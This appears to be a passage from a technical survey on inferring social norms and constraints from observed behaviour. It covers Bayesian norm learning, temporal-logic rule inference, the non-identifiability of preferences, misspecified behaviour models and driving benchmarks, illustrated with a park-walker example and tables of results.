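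Readable rules are harder to obtain when the state consists of many continuous measurements. In a workshop paper, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) describe a trade-off between methods that produce inspectable lists of forbidden states or logical rules and methods that handle complex problems but are hard to interpret. Baert's thesis includes one compromise, fitting a decision tree to the expert's behaviour. Each branch limits one measurement to an interval, so the tree describes safe behaviour as a set of boxes, which convert directly into formulas. *ILCL* (2025) searches for rules about the order of events by recombining parts of formulas, without a fixed template.

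### Assigning a probability to each rule

The logic programs above contain no measure of how certain each rule is. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give every candidate prohibition and obligation a probability and update it as they observe other agents. A prohibition names an action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a cell that contains apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For instance, a cleaner that finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

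The learner starts with a low probability for every rule. After seeing the other agents take actions $a_j$ in state $s$, it updates each rule $\nu$ separately:

$$P(\nu \mid s, a) \;\propto\; P(\nu)\,\prod_j \frac{e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a_j)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^{\nu}$ is the value of an action to an agent that pursues its own reward while complying with $\nu$ and no other rule. Violating a rule lowers this value, so the learner expects few violations of rules that are in force. To compute $Q^{\nu}$, the learner needs a model of what the others want, and errors in that model can lead it to infer false rules, just as errors in the nominal reward can.

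Suppose a learner in the park gives "keep off the lawn" a prior probability of 5% and assumes that the noisy walker would lose 10 points for violating it. One detour raises the probability to 31%, two raise it to 79% and three to 97%. One crossing then undoes the evidence of nearly four detours. Unlike Scobee and Sastry's search, this method can recover from a violation after enough further detours.

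Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method in Melting Pot, DeepMind's simulator for groups of agents. The agents ate apples, which grew more slowly as a nearby river became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, and a newcomer watched them for 300 steps while collecting apples itself. The newcomer learned most of the norms in that time, whereas methods that adjust habits in response to punishment need millions of steps. It did poorly on the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, ending with an average confidence of 0.4 in that norm. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the newcomer took the missed payments as evidence that they had no obligation to pay.

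The newcomer also accepted many false norms, where accepting a norm means giving it a probability of at least 95%. The table shows how often it was right after a quarter of the episode and at the end.

| Norms in force | Real norms accepted, 75 steps | Accepted norms that were real, 75 steps | Real norms accepted, 300 steps | Accepted norms that were real, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 15% | 57% | 6% |
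| 3 | 37% | 24% | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 25% | 47% | 83% | 32% |

With five norms in force, the final figures imply that the newcomer accepted about 13 of the 68 candidates, and that about four of those 13 were real. Some of the false norms described situations that never arose. For example, regular cleaning kept the river less than 55% polluted, so the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when pollution was above that level.

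Others overlapped with real norms. Because the method updates every rule separately, evidence for one rule doesn't weaken another that explains the same behaviour. In the park, "keep off the grass" and "keep off the middle cell" would both reach 97% after three detours. An exact calculation over combinations of rules would keep each near 50%, because either one alone explains the detours. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used separate updates because 68 candidate rules have about $3 \times 10^{20}$ combinations.

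### What sanctions add

None of these methods uses sanctions, so they have little basis for telling a norm from a widespread habit. If everyone in town walks around the lawn out of habit, a learner that expects norms will infer a norm against crossing it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that such beliefs can spread. When three learners with no norms to copy watched one another and tried out possible norms, they came to agree on several, many of which served no purpose. Their behaviour became uniform without anyone demanding it, so if a norm requires such a demand, they had acquired shared habits rather than norms.

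Observed sanctions help distinguish rules from preferences. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people may maintain a convention simply because it has precedent, but that a behaviour is normative only if there is also a convention of encouraging it or discouraging the alternative. One person who shouts at someone for walking on the grass might just be in a bad mood, but if many people object in the same way, their objections themselves follow a convention.

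The strength of a sanction as evidence for a norm depends on how much more likely it is under a norm than under a habit. Suppose an observer expects someone to object to 30% of crossings if there is a norm and to 1% if there is only a habit. Each objection then multiplies the odds of a norm by 30, and each crossing without an objection multiplies them by about 0.7. Roughly ten crossings without an objection cancel out one objection. Detours leave the odds unchanged because they are equally likely under both explanations.

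Where most people comply, there are few sanctions to observe. Oren and Meneguzzi propose combining their method, which learns from compliance, with methods that learn from sanctions.

A sanction also leaves open which rule it enforces, as *Reading the Room* (2026) points out. If somebody shouts at a woman crossing a lawn with her dog on a Sunday, the objection could be to the dog, the crossing or the day. To find out, the observer needs to see people cross without a dog, on a weekday, or both. Bystanders' reactions can also help. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* holds that sanctions work largely by showing onlookers what is normative, and defines a sanction as socially caused information that reverses which of two actions is more likely. If dog owners who heard the shout start going round the lawn and everyone else keeps crossing, the bystanders probably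 took the shout to be about the dog.

### Whether a reward can represent a norm

Matthias Scheutz and his colleagues at Tufts University argue that a learned reward does not represent norms as norms, even if it produces perfect compliance. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little argue that agents that learn rewards never abstract any normative principle, so they can't reason about norms or trade them off, and they have the trouble with conflicts and explanations that *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) cites two further criticisms, that people find rewards hard to understand and correct, and that some norms depend on time in ways that rewards may be unable to represent.

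The 2017 paper instead infers a formula in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The search favours short formulas that the demonstrator satisfies much better than an agent acting at random would. The size of a violation is the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted from the record to make the formula true.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the point about time with a simulated care robot. A person occasionally signals that they want care, or that they no longer want it, and the robot should follow the latest signal. The state recorded any current signal and whether the robot had given care on the previous step. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned from 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. In each of 500 trials, the resulting policy chose the wrong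 action on 30% to 70% of steps. Kasenberg and colleagues attribute these errors to the state not storing the last signal.

The experiment does not show that a reward needs such a memory here. The state records the robot's previous action, so the robot can follow the last signal by obeying any new signal and otherwise repeating that action. A reward of 1 for each action that fits this pattern would produce the right behaviour. But the algorithm's reward had one feature for each of the six states and none for actions. Because the person's signals were random whatever the robot did, a reward based only on states makes the advantage of giving care over withholding it the same in every state. The robot will either always give care, never give it, or be indifferent, and in each case it will be wrong about half the time.

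The objection is stronger for other norms, such as a rule that anyone who crosses the lawn must rake it before leaving the park. The walker's position doesn't show whether there is any raking to do, so no reward based only on position and action can express the rule. This problem is solved if the state also records whether the walker has crossed and not yet raked. Kasenberg and colleagues concede this, but reply that designers would need to know the norm in advance to choose what to record, and that recording an agent's whole history instead would make the state space unmanageable. Their method translates each candidate formula into an automaton that tracks only the relevant history. They accept that learning a reward and the necessary memory together might also work.

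Rewards can also keep norms separate. Because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan subtract a separate penalty for each norm, the agent can identify which norm changed its decision, and a designer can remove one without affecting the rest. SYMPLEX also enforces its logical rules through penalties in a reward. Scheutz and Little describe an earlier method from their own group that gives each norm a weight and, when norms conflict, minimises the total weight of the violations, which is also a sum of penalties. The criticism is correct for a single fitted reward that mixes everything together, but not for rewards in general.

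Writing a rule down explicitly also doesn't show that the agent was following it. Kasenberg and colleagues applied their norm inference to agents in a 4-by-4 grid that were only maximising random rewards. There were no norms to find, yet in many of the 50 trials an apprentice that followed the inferred norms earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. They defend this by appealing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. That is a fair defence of the method for predicting behaviour, but the result is a reason for caution when using it to separate rules from preferences, because it can describe a pure preference as a norm.

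Scheutz and Little's own learner has the same difficulty. It classifies an action as obligatory if every expert takes it in a given state, permitted if the experts differ, and forbidden if none of them takes it. They acknowledge that an action classified as obligatory may simply be the best one. The learner then looks for changes that all experts bring about. In a simulated supermarket, it can infer obligations to have a basket at some point and to have paid for the shopping. Both obligations have the same form, although most shops require payment and a basket is usually just convenient.

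### The cost of choosing the words

These methods can find only rules that their vocabulary can express. SYMPLEX could learn to avoid the pothole because it had a term for the position just before one. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, the five real norms were among the 68 candidates. Suppose the park bans people only from newly seeded grass, but the observer's vocabulary has a single word for all grass. Walkers cross the old grass freely, so a strict search finds no rule about grass and falls back on a list of cells that will be useless elsewhere. A Bayesian learner may instead assign high probability to whichever wrong rule fits best, because it compares only the candidates it has.

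Adding more terms reduces this risk but brings back the problem that statements were meant to solve. With 1,000 kinds of place and 1,000 conditions, there are a million statements of the form "never enter X while Y", and many will fit any short record by chance. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a given set of propositions, and point out that inverse reinforcement learning usually depends on given features. With either method, the observer must decide in advance which distinctions could matter.

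Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using language models to reduce this dependence. A norm could then be an ordinary sentence, and a model could judge whether behaviour complies with it and use general knowledge to supply the prior probabilities. This would help most with familiar rules, such as keeping off newly seeded grass. *Reading the Room* argues that norms change too quickly, and differ too much between communities, for models to rely on knowledge from training. For a related reason, Li and colleagues made the norms in their simulated communities arbitrary, so that a model would have to infer them from what it observed there.

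## Errors and false beliefs that look like rules

Every method so far assumes that an agent's actions serve its aims, apart from random noise. But the walker in the park may take the detour because they haven't noticed that the lawn leads to the goal, or because they believe a hidden ditch blocks the way. Such a belief can last for years, because someone who never steps onto the lawn never finds out that there is no ditch. The walker may also just be repeating yesterday's route.

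Habit is most misleading when the whole record comes from one person. Suppose a walker repeats the previous day's route on 95% of days and on the rest chooses afresh, with an 88% chance of crossing the lawn. The probability of ten detours in a row is then about 8%. An observer who treats the ten walks as separate decisions calculates it as 6 in 10 billion and infers that crossing is banned. Ten detours by ten different people would be much better evidence of a ban.

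### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term *planner* for the link between what an agent wants and what it does. A planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. It contains the agent's biases and false beliefs as well as its reasoning. A planner and a reward together explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

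Any reward can be part of such an explanation, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. More observations don't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. The ambiguity is milder when an agent is optimal, because an observer can reduce it by watching the agent in other environments. If nothing is known about the planner, watching the agent in ten more parks doesn't reduce the ambiguity, because the planner could still ignore the reward and return a longer policy that covers those parks too.

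Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy. For the walker who takes the detour, they are:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and takes the detour | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the step with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step of the detour, 0 for any other step |
| Takes the step with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step of the detour, 0 for any other step |

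Nobody would believe these explanations, but a more plausible one can also be reversed. If a planner that pursues $R$ fits the behaviour, so does a planner that works against its own reward, paired with $-R$. The two pairs predict exactly the same walks but call for opposite kinds of help, so an assistant that accepted the reversed pair would try to make the walker late.

The possible harm is large. An assistant's *regret* is the difference between the best return available under the person's true reward and the return the assistant achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

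### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K(x)$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute the policy, since a program only has to apply $p$ to $R$. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the pair:

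$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1$$

Let $p_\pi$ be the planner that always returns $\pi$. A short program can build it from the policy and add a reward of zero, so

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest, so the empty explanation is always close in simplicity to the simplest one. The same is true of the other two pairs in the table. Reversing a sensible pair adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's reward from its opposite either.

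The constants depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is one character long, so the result covers only languages that can briefly express operations such as "apply this planner" or "reverse the sign". Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other bad pairs to meet this requirement.

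They also conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex than the empty ones, partly because a full account of human error needs a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include such differences. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture, and is enough to show that we can't infer what someone wants from simplicity alone.

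### Rules as a third unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider rules, but their argument extends to them directly. If the planner takes a reward $R$ and a set of rules $C$, an explanation must satisfy $p(R, C) = \pi$. A planner can ignore both inputs and always return $\pi$, so every combination of reward and rules fits the observed behaviour. The behaviour does not even show whether a rule forbids or requires an action, because someone who does the opposite of what the rules require would take the detour in a park where crossing the lawn is compulsory.

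Preferring short rules helps the observer choose between candidate rules only after fixing the planner and the reward, and it doesn't settle whether a rule exists. A short rule may also make the walker's policy shorter to describe, but this equally shortens the description of a planner that simply returns the policy, because the shortest program for the policy can use the same regularity without encoding it as a rule.

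### What modest assumptions can do

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a minimal set of them, with enough data, will suffice to infer the rest.

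This hope seems reasonable for everyday behaviour. Assuming that people pursue their aims more often than they work against them rules out the reversed pair. Assuming that they would act differently if they wanted something else rules out the planner that ignores its reward. And if wants depend on a few features of the world, rather than on a list of the person's own movements, we can also rule out a reward for each step of the detour.

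Ordinary experiments then become informative. Suppose the observer considers only four reasons for the detour and assumes that a habit breaks when someone has to take another route for a week. The table shows which route a walker whose choices involve little randomness would take after each of three changes, tried separately.

| Reason for the detour | Walker receives an accurate map of the ground | Upper path reopens after a week's closure | Park announces that anyone may cross |
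|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Detour | Detour | Lawn |
| Belief that the lawn is impassable | Lawn | Detour | Lawn |
| Habit | Detour | Lawn | Detour |
| Dislike of grass | Detour | Detour | Detour |

The announcement lets the observer distinguish a ban from a dislike, but not a ban from a false belief, because the walker also learns from it that the lawn is passable. The observer therefore also needs the map.

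People find it harder to agree on assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An observer who relies on one community's idea of what is rational may therefore confuse another community's rules with its errors.

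### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

In practice, observers choose one planner and hope that it is close enough to the agent's real one. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls the assumed planner a *behavioural model*. Most methods assume some form of noisy optimality, although data generated under such assumptions differ observably from human data. Skalse argues that no realistic model will be free of error, so it is important to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. The thesis gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far an agent's behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward is faulty. Such faults matter less to someone who only wants to imitate the agent than to someone who wants to know its motives.

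Suppose a walker in the park obeys a strict ban on crossing the lawn, but absent-mindedly crosses it on one walk in a hundred. The maximum entropy model does not account for absent-mindedness, so it fits the crossings with a finite penalty of about 6.60. If building work then raises the advantage of the direct route from 2 points to 5, the model predicts crossings on 17% of walks, although the walker still crosses on 1%. For a walker who crosses on a quarter of walks because of a penalty of 3.10, the same absent-mindedness would lower the estimate only to about 3.06. Small errors in the model therefore most distort the estimates for rules that people almost always keep.

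A consistent bias can also look like a rule. Suppose climbing a stile takes a walker 3 points of effort now and saves 5 points of walking later. This walker gives later effort only half its weight, so the saving feels like 2.5 and the walker goes round. An observer who assumes that the walker weighs present and later effort equally would infer a penalty of more than 2 for using the stile. The observer could discover the mistake by asking the walker to choose a route the day before. Both efforts would then lie in the future and count half, so the walker would choose the stile, while someone obeying a rule would still go round. Some methods infer biases along with preferences, but only the biases that the researcher has thought to include.

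The noise can represent either mistakes or reasons that are partly hidden from the observer. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same choice probabilities from a model in which people always choose the best action, but for reasons the observer only partly sees. A walker who occasionally breaks the lawn rule may have slipped, or may have been late for a doctor's appointment. The difference matters to an assistant because it should prevent a slip, but perhaps shouldn't stop someone from taking a shortcut to the doctor.

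### Preferences and beliefs

False beliefs are the part of the planner that observers most easily confuse with rules and preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent Bob win, but he has been betting confidently. When Alice calls, she may trust the odds and want the money, or she may trust Bob's confidence and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards would show which outcome she wants, because her beliefs would no longer be in doubt.

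Without such an opportunity, beliefs add far more unknowns than behaviour can determine. In the ten-cell grid, the policy could not determine even the rewards alone, and the agent's beliefs about where each action leads can add 360 more unknowns.

Economists usually deal with unknown beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate the probabilities from data and treat them as known. To determine the rewards as well, they may assume they know the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction in which readers can always stop, and the researchers set the value of stopping to zero. If that value is wrong, predictions for new conditions can be wrong too. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions without modelling beliefs also implicitly assume rational expectations.

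An observer who assumes a particular reward can infer beliefs instead. In a 2025 study of professional tennis, Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They also restricted the form of the servers' beliefs, which let them estimate what servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction. They attributed the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. An observer who assumed the servers' beliefs were accurate might have concluded that a coach had forbidden certain serves.

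Constraint inference holds the reward and beliefs fixed and infers the rule, so a false belief can look like a prohibition. The tennis study holds the reward fixed and allows no private rules, so a coach's instruction would look like a false belief. Rawat and Rust note that few researchers have tried to establish whether poor choices come from irrational beliefs or from an inability to optimise.

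### Demonstrators who don't know the way

An observer may be able to say how badly people choose without knowing why. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this idea to learn from several imperfect demonstrators who share the same true reward. For each demonstrator $k$, the observer declares a bound $\epsilon_k$ on how much reward the demonstrator loses through errors. With $\rho_k$ as the demonstrator's occupancy measure, a reward remains possible only if

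$$\max_{\rho}\; \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a) \;-\; \sum_{s,a}\rho_k(s,a)\,r(s,a) \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

In the park, let $x$ be the total penalty on grass, whatever its source. A walker who takes the detour loses $2 - x$ compared with crossing. If the observer assumes that this walker loses at most 0.5 through error, then $x$ must be at least 1.5. If a second walker crosses, the same bound implies that $x$ is at most 2.5. If the bound for the first walker were 2, the detour would not be evidence of a penalty, because error alone could explain it. By choosing the bound, the observer decides in advance how much avoidance can be attributed to mistakes.

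Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator's behaviour is close to ideal. This requires the demonstrators' strengths to vary enough that their limits together rule out the wrong rewards.

The experimenters tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could each carry an agent from one cell to another. Demonstrators who didn't know about a portal walked past it. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, which none of the others knew. The experimenters set every bound to 0.1 and compared their method with a maximum entropy method. The table shows how far the ideal behaviour falls short of the best possible under the learned reward, averaged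 over 20 maps, so zero is perfect.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one portal, most of them walked past any given portal, and the maximum entropy method hardly improved with more data. That method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, so it treats widespread ignorance of a portal as a preference for not using it. The new method benefits from even one demonstrator who knows the portal.

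The guarantee fails if a bound is too small, because the method may then exclude the true reward. The researchers suggest tuning unknown bounds, and describe this as a limitation. The guarantee also requires someone to know each portal. If everyone in town believes the lawn is impassable, nobody's walks will contradict a large penalty on grass. The framework also doesn't represent rules separately, so $x$ may still be a fine, a dislike or a mixture of the two.

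### Weighing values against norms

Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tried to estimate how much an agent cares about its own values and how much about a norm. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Their simulated proposers had a fixed preference between wealth and fairness, which determined the demand $d_{\text{value}}$ that they would make on their own. They also estimated what responders regarded as normal, $d_{\text{norm}}$, as the midpoint between the lowest demand rejected so far and the highest accepted. The actual demand was a weighted average:

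$$d = w\,d_{\text{value}} + (1-w)\,d_{\text{norm}}$$

A single demand can't reveal both the preference and the weight $w$. The following three proposers all demand 600 when the norm is 500, and differ only when it changes:

| Demand based on values | Weight on values | Demand when the norm is 500 | Demand when the norm is 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 700 | 0.5 | 600 | 650 |
| 900 | 0.25 | 600 | 675 |

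The estimator searched about 19,000 combinations of preference and weight to find those that best fitted the demands. With up to four rounds of play, an average of 69 combinations fitted equally well. After ten rounds, the estimator found a unique answer in 57.4% of cases, and further rounds raised this only to about 60%. Ordinary play often leaves the norm almost unchanged, and because demands are whole numbers, a small change in the norm may not affect them. If a proposer gives values no weight, no amount of play would reveal their preference between wealth and fairness.

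Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then let the estimator choose its interactions. In one method, it played the responder, rejecting demands lower than any rejected before and accepting demands higher than any accepted before. This moved the norm further than ordinary play did and raised the share of unique answers to 86.7%, after an average of 8.2 extra rounds. In the other method, the estimator asked what the proposer would have demanded next if an earlier response had been the opposite, choosing the round where the answer would be most informative. This method reached 83.5% with an average of 1.8 questions. When the estimator could set the norm directly to any value from 0 to 1,000, it found a unique answer in 97% of cases. When the norm was limited to a more realistic range of 500 to 1,000, the results were about the same as with the other two methods.

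The estimator had a large advantage because it had the formula the proposers used to make decisions. The researchers present this as their normative assumption, and ambiguity remained despite it. They calibrated the proposers to data from human players but did not test the method on people. People might also struggle to say what they would have done after a different response.

The formula also leaves out an alternative explanation. A proposer who cares only about money would also lower a demand after a rejection, because another rejection would leave them with nothing. The estimate would then count fear of rejection as respect for a norm. A version of the game in which the responder can object to the split but not block it would distinguish the two motives, since a proposer who only feared rejection would demand the full 1,000.

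## Tests in driving simulators and recorded traffic

Researchers often test these methods on driving, because drivers have different destinations and styles but share a traffic code, such as stopping at red lights. An observer who compares many drivers can attribute the differences between them to destination and style, and look for rules in the behaviour they share. Some shared behaviour still reflects preference, as with the shared reward for speed that GRID found in Highway-Env.

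In most driving experiments, the researchers choose the rule. They train simulated drivers to obey a limit, then check whether a method finds it or at least produces driving that obeys it. Experiments on recorded human driving can't include this check, because nobody knows which rules the drivers were following. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note that people settle on a speed and a distance from other cars according to traffic, weather, the law and custom. A recording shows only the resulting speed and distance. For example, the following distances that Gaurav and colleagues inferred from German motorway traffic look sensible, but there is no known rule to compare them with.

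### Limits planted in motorway traffic

Liu and colleagues took HighD, a set of recordings of German motorways, and cut it into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. In each episode, the simulator picks a scenario and gives the agent control of one car, while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The agent observes 76 numbers, such as its own speed and its distance from nearby cars. It has to reach its destination without leaving the road, hitting anything or running out of time.

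The demonstrations came from a trained agent that knew the task reward and one of two limits, either to stay below 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or to keep at least 20 metres from other cars. The experimenters discarded any drive that broke the limit.

Liu and colleagues explain why neither limit is close to a real traffic rule. Speed limits of 30 or 35 metres per second would be closer to those in most countries, but the recorded roads had no speed limit. The controlled car starts at its recorded speed, so in many scenarios it would have broken a limit of 35 before the agent did anything. For distance, the usual advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front means 60 metres at the average recorded speed. When the experimenters required 40 or 60 metres, even an agent that knew the rule often drove off the road to keep its distance. They settled on 20 metres, which is a gap of two thirds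 of a second at that speed. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can find a limit that simulated drivers can keep, and provides no evidence about the rules that people follow on motorways.

All four methods in the comparison knew the task reward. One trained a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's and used its output as the constraint. Another was the imitation baseline from Anwar and colleagues' robot tests, and the third was their feasibility network. The fourth, VICRL, was new. Where the feasibility network gives each move a single value $\phi$, VICRL learns a probability distribution $q$ over the possible values by maximising

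$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \phi)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\phi \mid \mathcal{D}) \,\|\, p(\phi)\big)$$

The first term favours feasibilities that explain the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. The second keeps the distribution close to a prior $p(\phi)$, which makes the method less likely to forbid more than it needs to. During training, the agent must obey constraints sampled from the distribution, so it is more cautious where the rule is uncertain.

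In the table, the violation rate is the share of drives that broke the planted limit, and the reward excludes anything earned after a violation.

| Method | Violations, speed | Reward, speed | Violations, distance | Reward, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation baseline | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier as constraint | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Anwar and colleagues | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
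| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The imitation baseline broke the limits least often but drove worst. It left the road far more often than the other methods, and a car that soon leaves the road has little opportunity to speed or tailgate. VICRL had significantly fewer violations than Anwar and colleagues' method in both tests, but it still broke the limit in a quarter to a third of its drives. Rewards varied so much between drives (standard deviations were 10 to 12 for every method except the imitation baseline) that the smaller differences in reward between methods mean little. None of the methods reliably avoided collisions. When the experimenters imposed both limits at once, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell sharply.

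The benchmark's most useful result for separating rules from preferences comes from four 7-by-7 grids, where the experimenters could compare the learned constraints with the true ones cell by cell. Every method except the imitation baseline mostly learned to behave much like the expert, but the learned constraints differed considerably from the true ones, usually by forbidding too much. In the motorway tests, Liu and colleagues judged constraints only by the resulting behaviour, so the same error could have gone unnoticed.

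Later work has questioned the benchmark's assumptions more than it has improved driving scores on it. Hugessen and colleagues found that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can compete with Anwar and colleagues' method, but they used simulated robots, so their result doesn't show which method would do best in traffic. MMICRL's preliminary motorway test allowed two groups of cars to keep different distances, whereas the 2022 benchmark gave every expert the same limit.

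### A social style from mixed demonstrations

Recorded traffic includes both patient and pushy drivers. A method that fits a single reward to all of them may average their styles or settle on one group arbitrarily. Methods such as MOCI learn a separate reward for each group, but somebody still has to decide which group an automated car should resemble. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, lets the designer make that choice before training.

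Koev writes two reward signals by hand. The individual signal $r_{\text{own}}$ rewards progress, speed and arrival, and penalises collisions and delay. The social signal $r_{\text{social}}$ measures the car's effect on its neighbours. It is positive when the car slows down near a junction while others are approaching, and negative when the car makes others brake by more than one metre per second. Away from such encounters it is zero. The designer combines the two by choosing an angle $\alpha$:

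$$R_{\alpha}(s,a) = \cos(\alpha)\, r_{\text{own}}(s,a) + \sin(\alpha)\, r_{\text{social}}(s,a)$$

Only the driver's own progress counts at 0°, which Koev calls egoistic. The driver's progress and the effect on others count equally at 45° (prosocial), and only the effect on others counts at 90° (altruistic).

The learning algorithm, IQ-Learn, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action directly from demonstrations. It then calculates the reward implied by those values, $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. Koev adds a penalty for straying from the designer's target:

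$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(r(s,a) - \lambda R_{\alpha}(s,a)\big)^2\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the scale of the target. In the experiments, the target uses discounted totals of the two signals to match the scale of $Q$. Many rewards fit the mixed demonstrations, and the penalty selects one close to the target. General driving skill thus comes from the demonstrations and social style from the designer. The penalty resolves the ambiguity without adding evidence about what the recorded drivers wanted.

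The demonstrations in every test came in equal parts from simulated egoistic, prosocial and altruistic experts. The first test used a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent's path crossed that of one other car. Without the penalty, the agent waited four steps, until the other car had passed. With an egoistic target, it drove straight on and made the other car wait. With a prosocial target, it waited one step, which was enough to let the other car through. With an altruistic target, it again waited four steps.

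The second test, on a 7-by-7 grid, added a choice of speeds and random traffic with right of way. The egoistic agent drove through the junction at full speed regardless of traffic. The prosocial agent stopped for a car one cell away and sometimes crossed when the nearest car was at least three cells away. The altruistic agent and the agent trained without the penalty both stopped before the junction and never crossed, even when there was no traffic.

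The third test used a four-way junction without traffic lights in Highway-Env. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no penalty | 18% | 24% | 58% | 10 km/h |
| Learned, egoistic | 29% | 55% | 16% | 20 km/h |
| Egoistic expert | 29% | 70% | 1% | 28 km/h |
| Learned, prosocial | 23% | 46% | 32% | 16 km/h |
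| Prosocial expert | 25% | 54% | 21% | 16 km/h |
| Learned, altruistic | 11% | 1% | 88% | 4 km/h |
| Altruistic expert | 29% | 0% | 71% | 6 km/h |

Changing the target to make the learned drivers more considerate reduced both crashes and arrivals. Koev describes this as a trade-off between social alignment and driving competence, and considers the prosocial setting the most practical. But collisions fell mostly because the drivers crossed less often. Among drives that ended in either an arrival or a crash, crashes made up 35% for the egoistic driver, 33% for the prosocial one and 92% for the altruistic one.

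The learned prosocial driver's collision rate was 2 points below its expert's, which Koev also cites as direct evidence that the method separates physical skill from social intent. The difference is no larger than the variation between seeds. The learned driver also arrived less often than the expert, and by the same calculation its share of crashes was slightly higher (33% compared with 32%).

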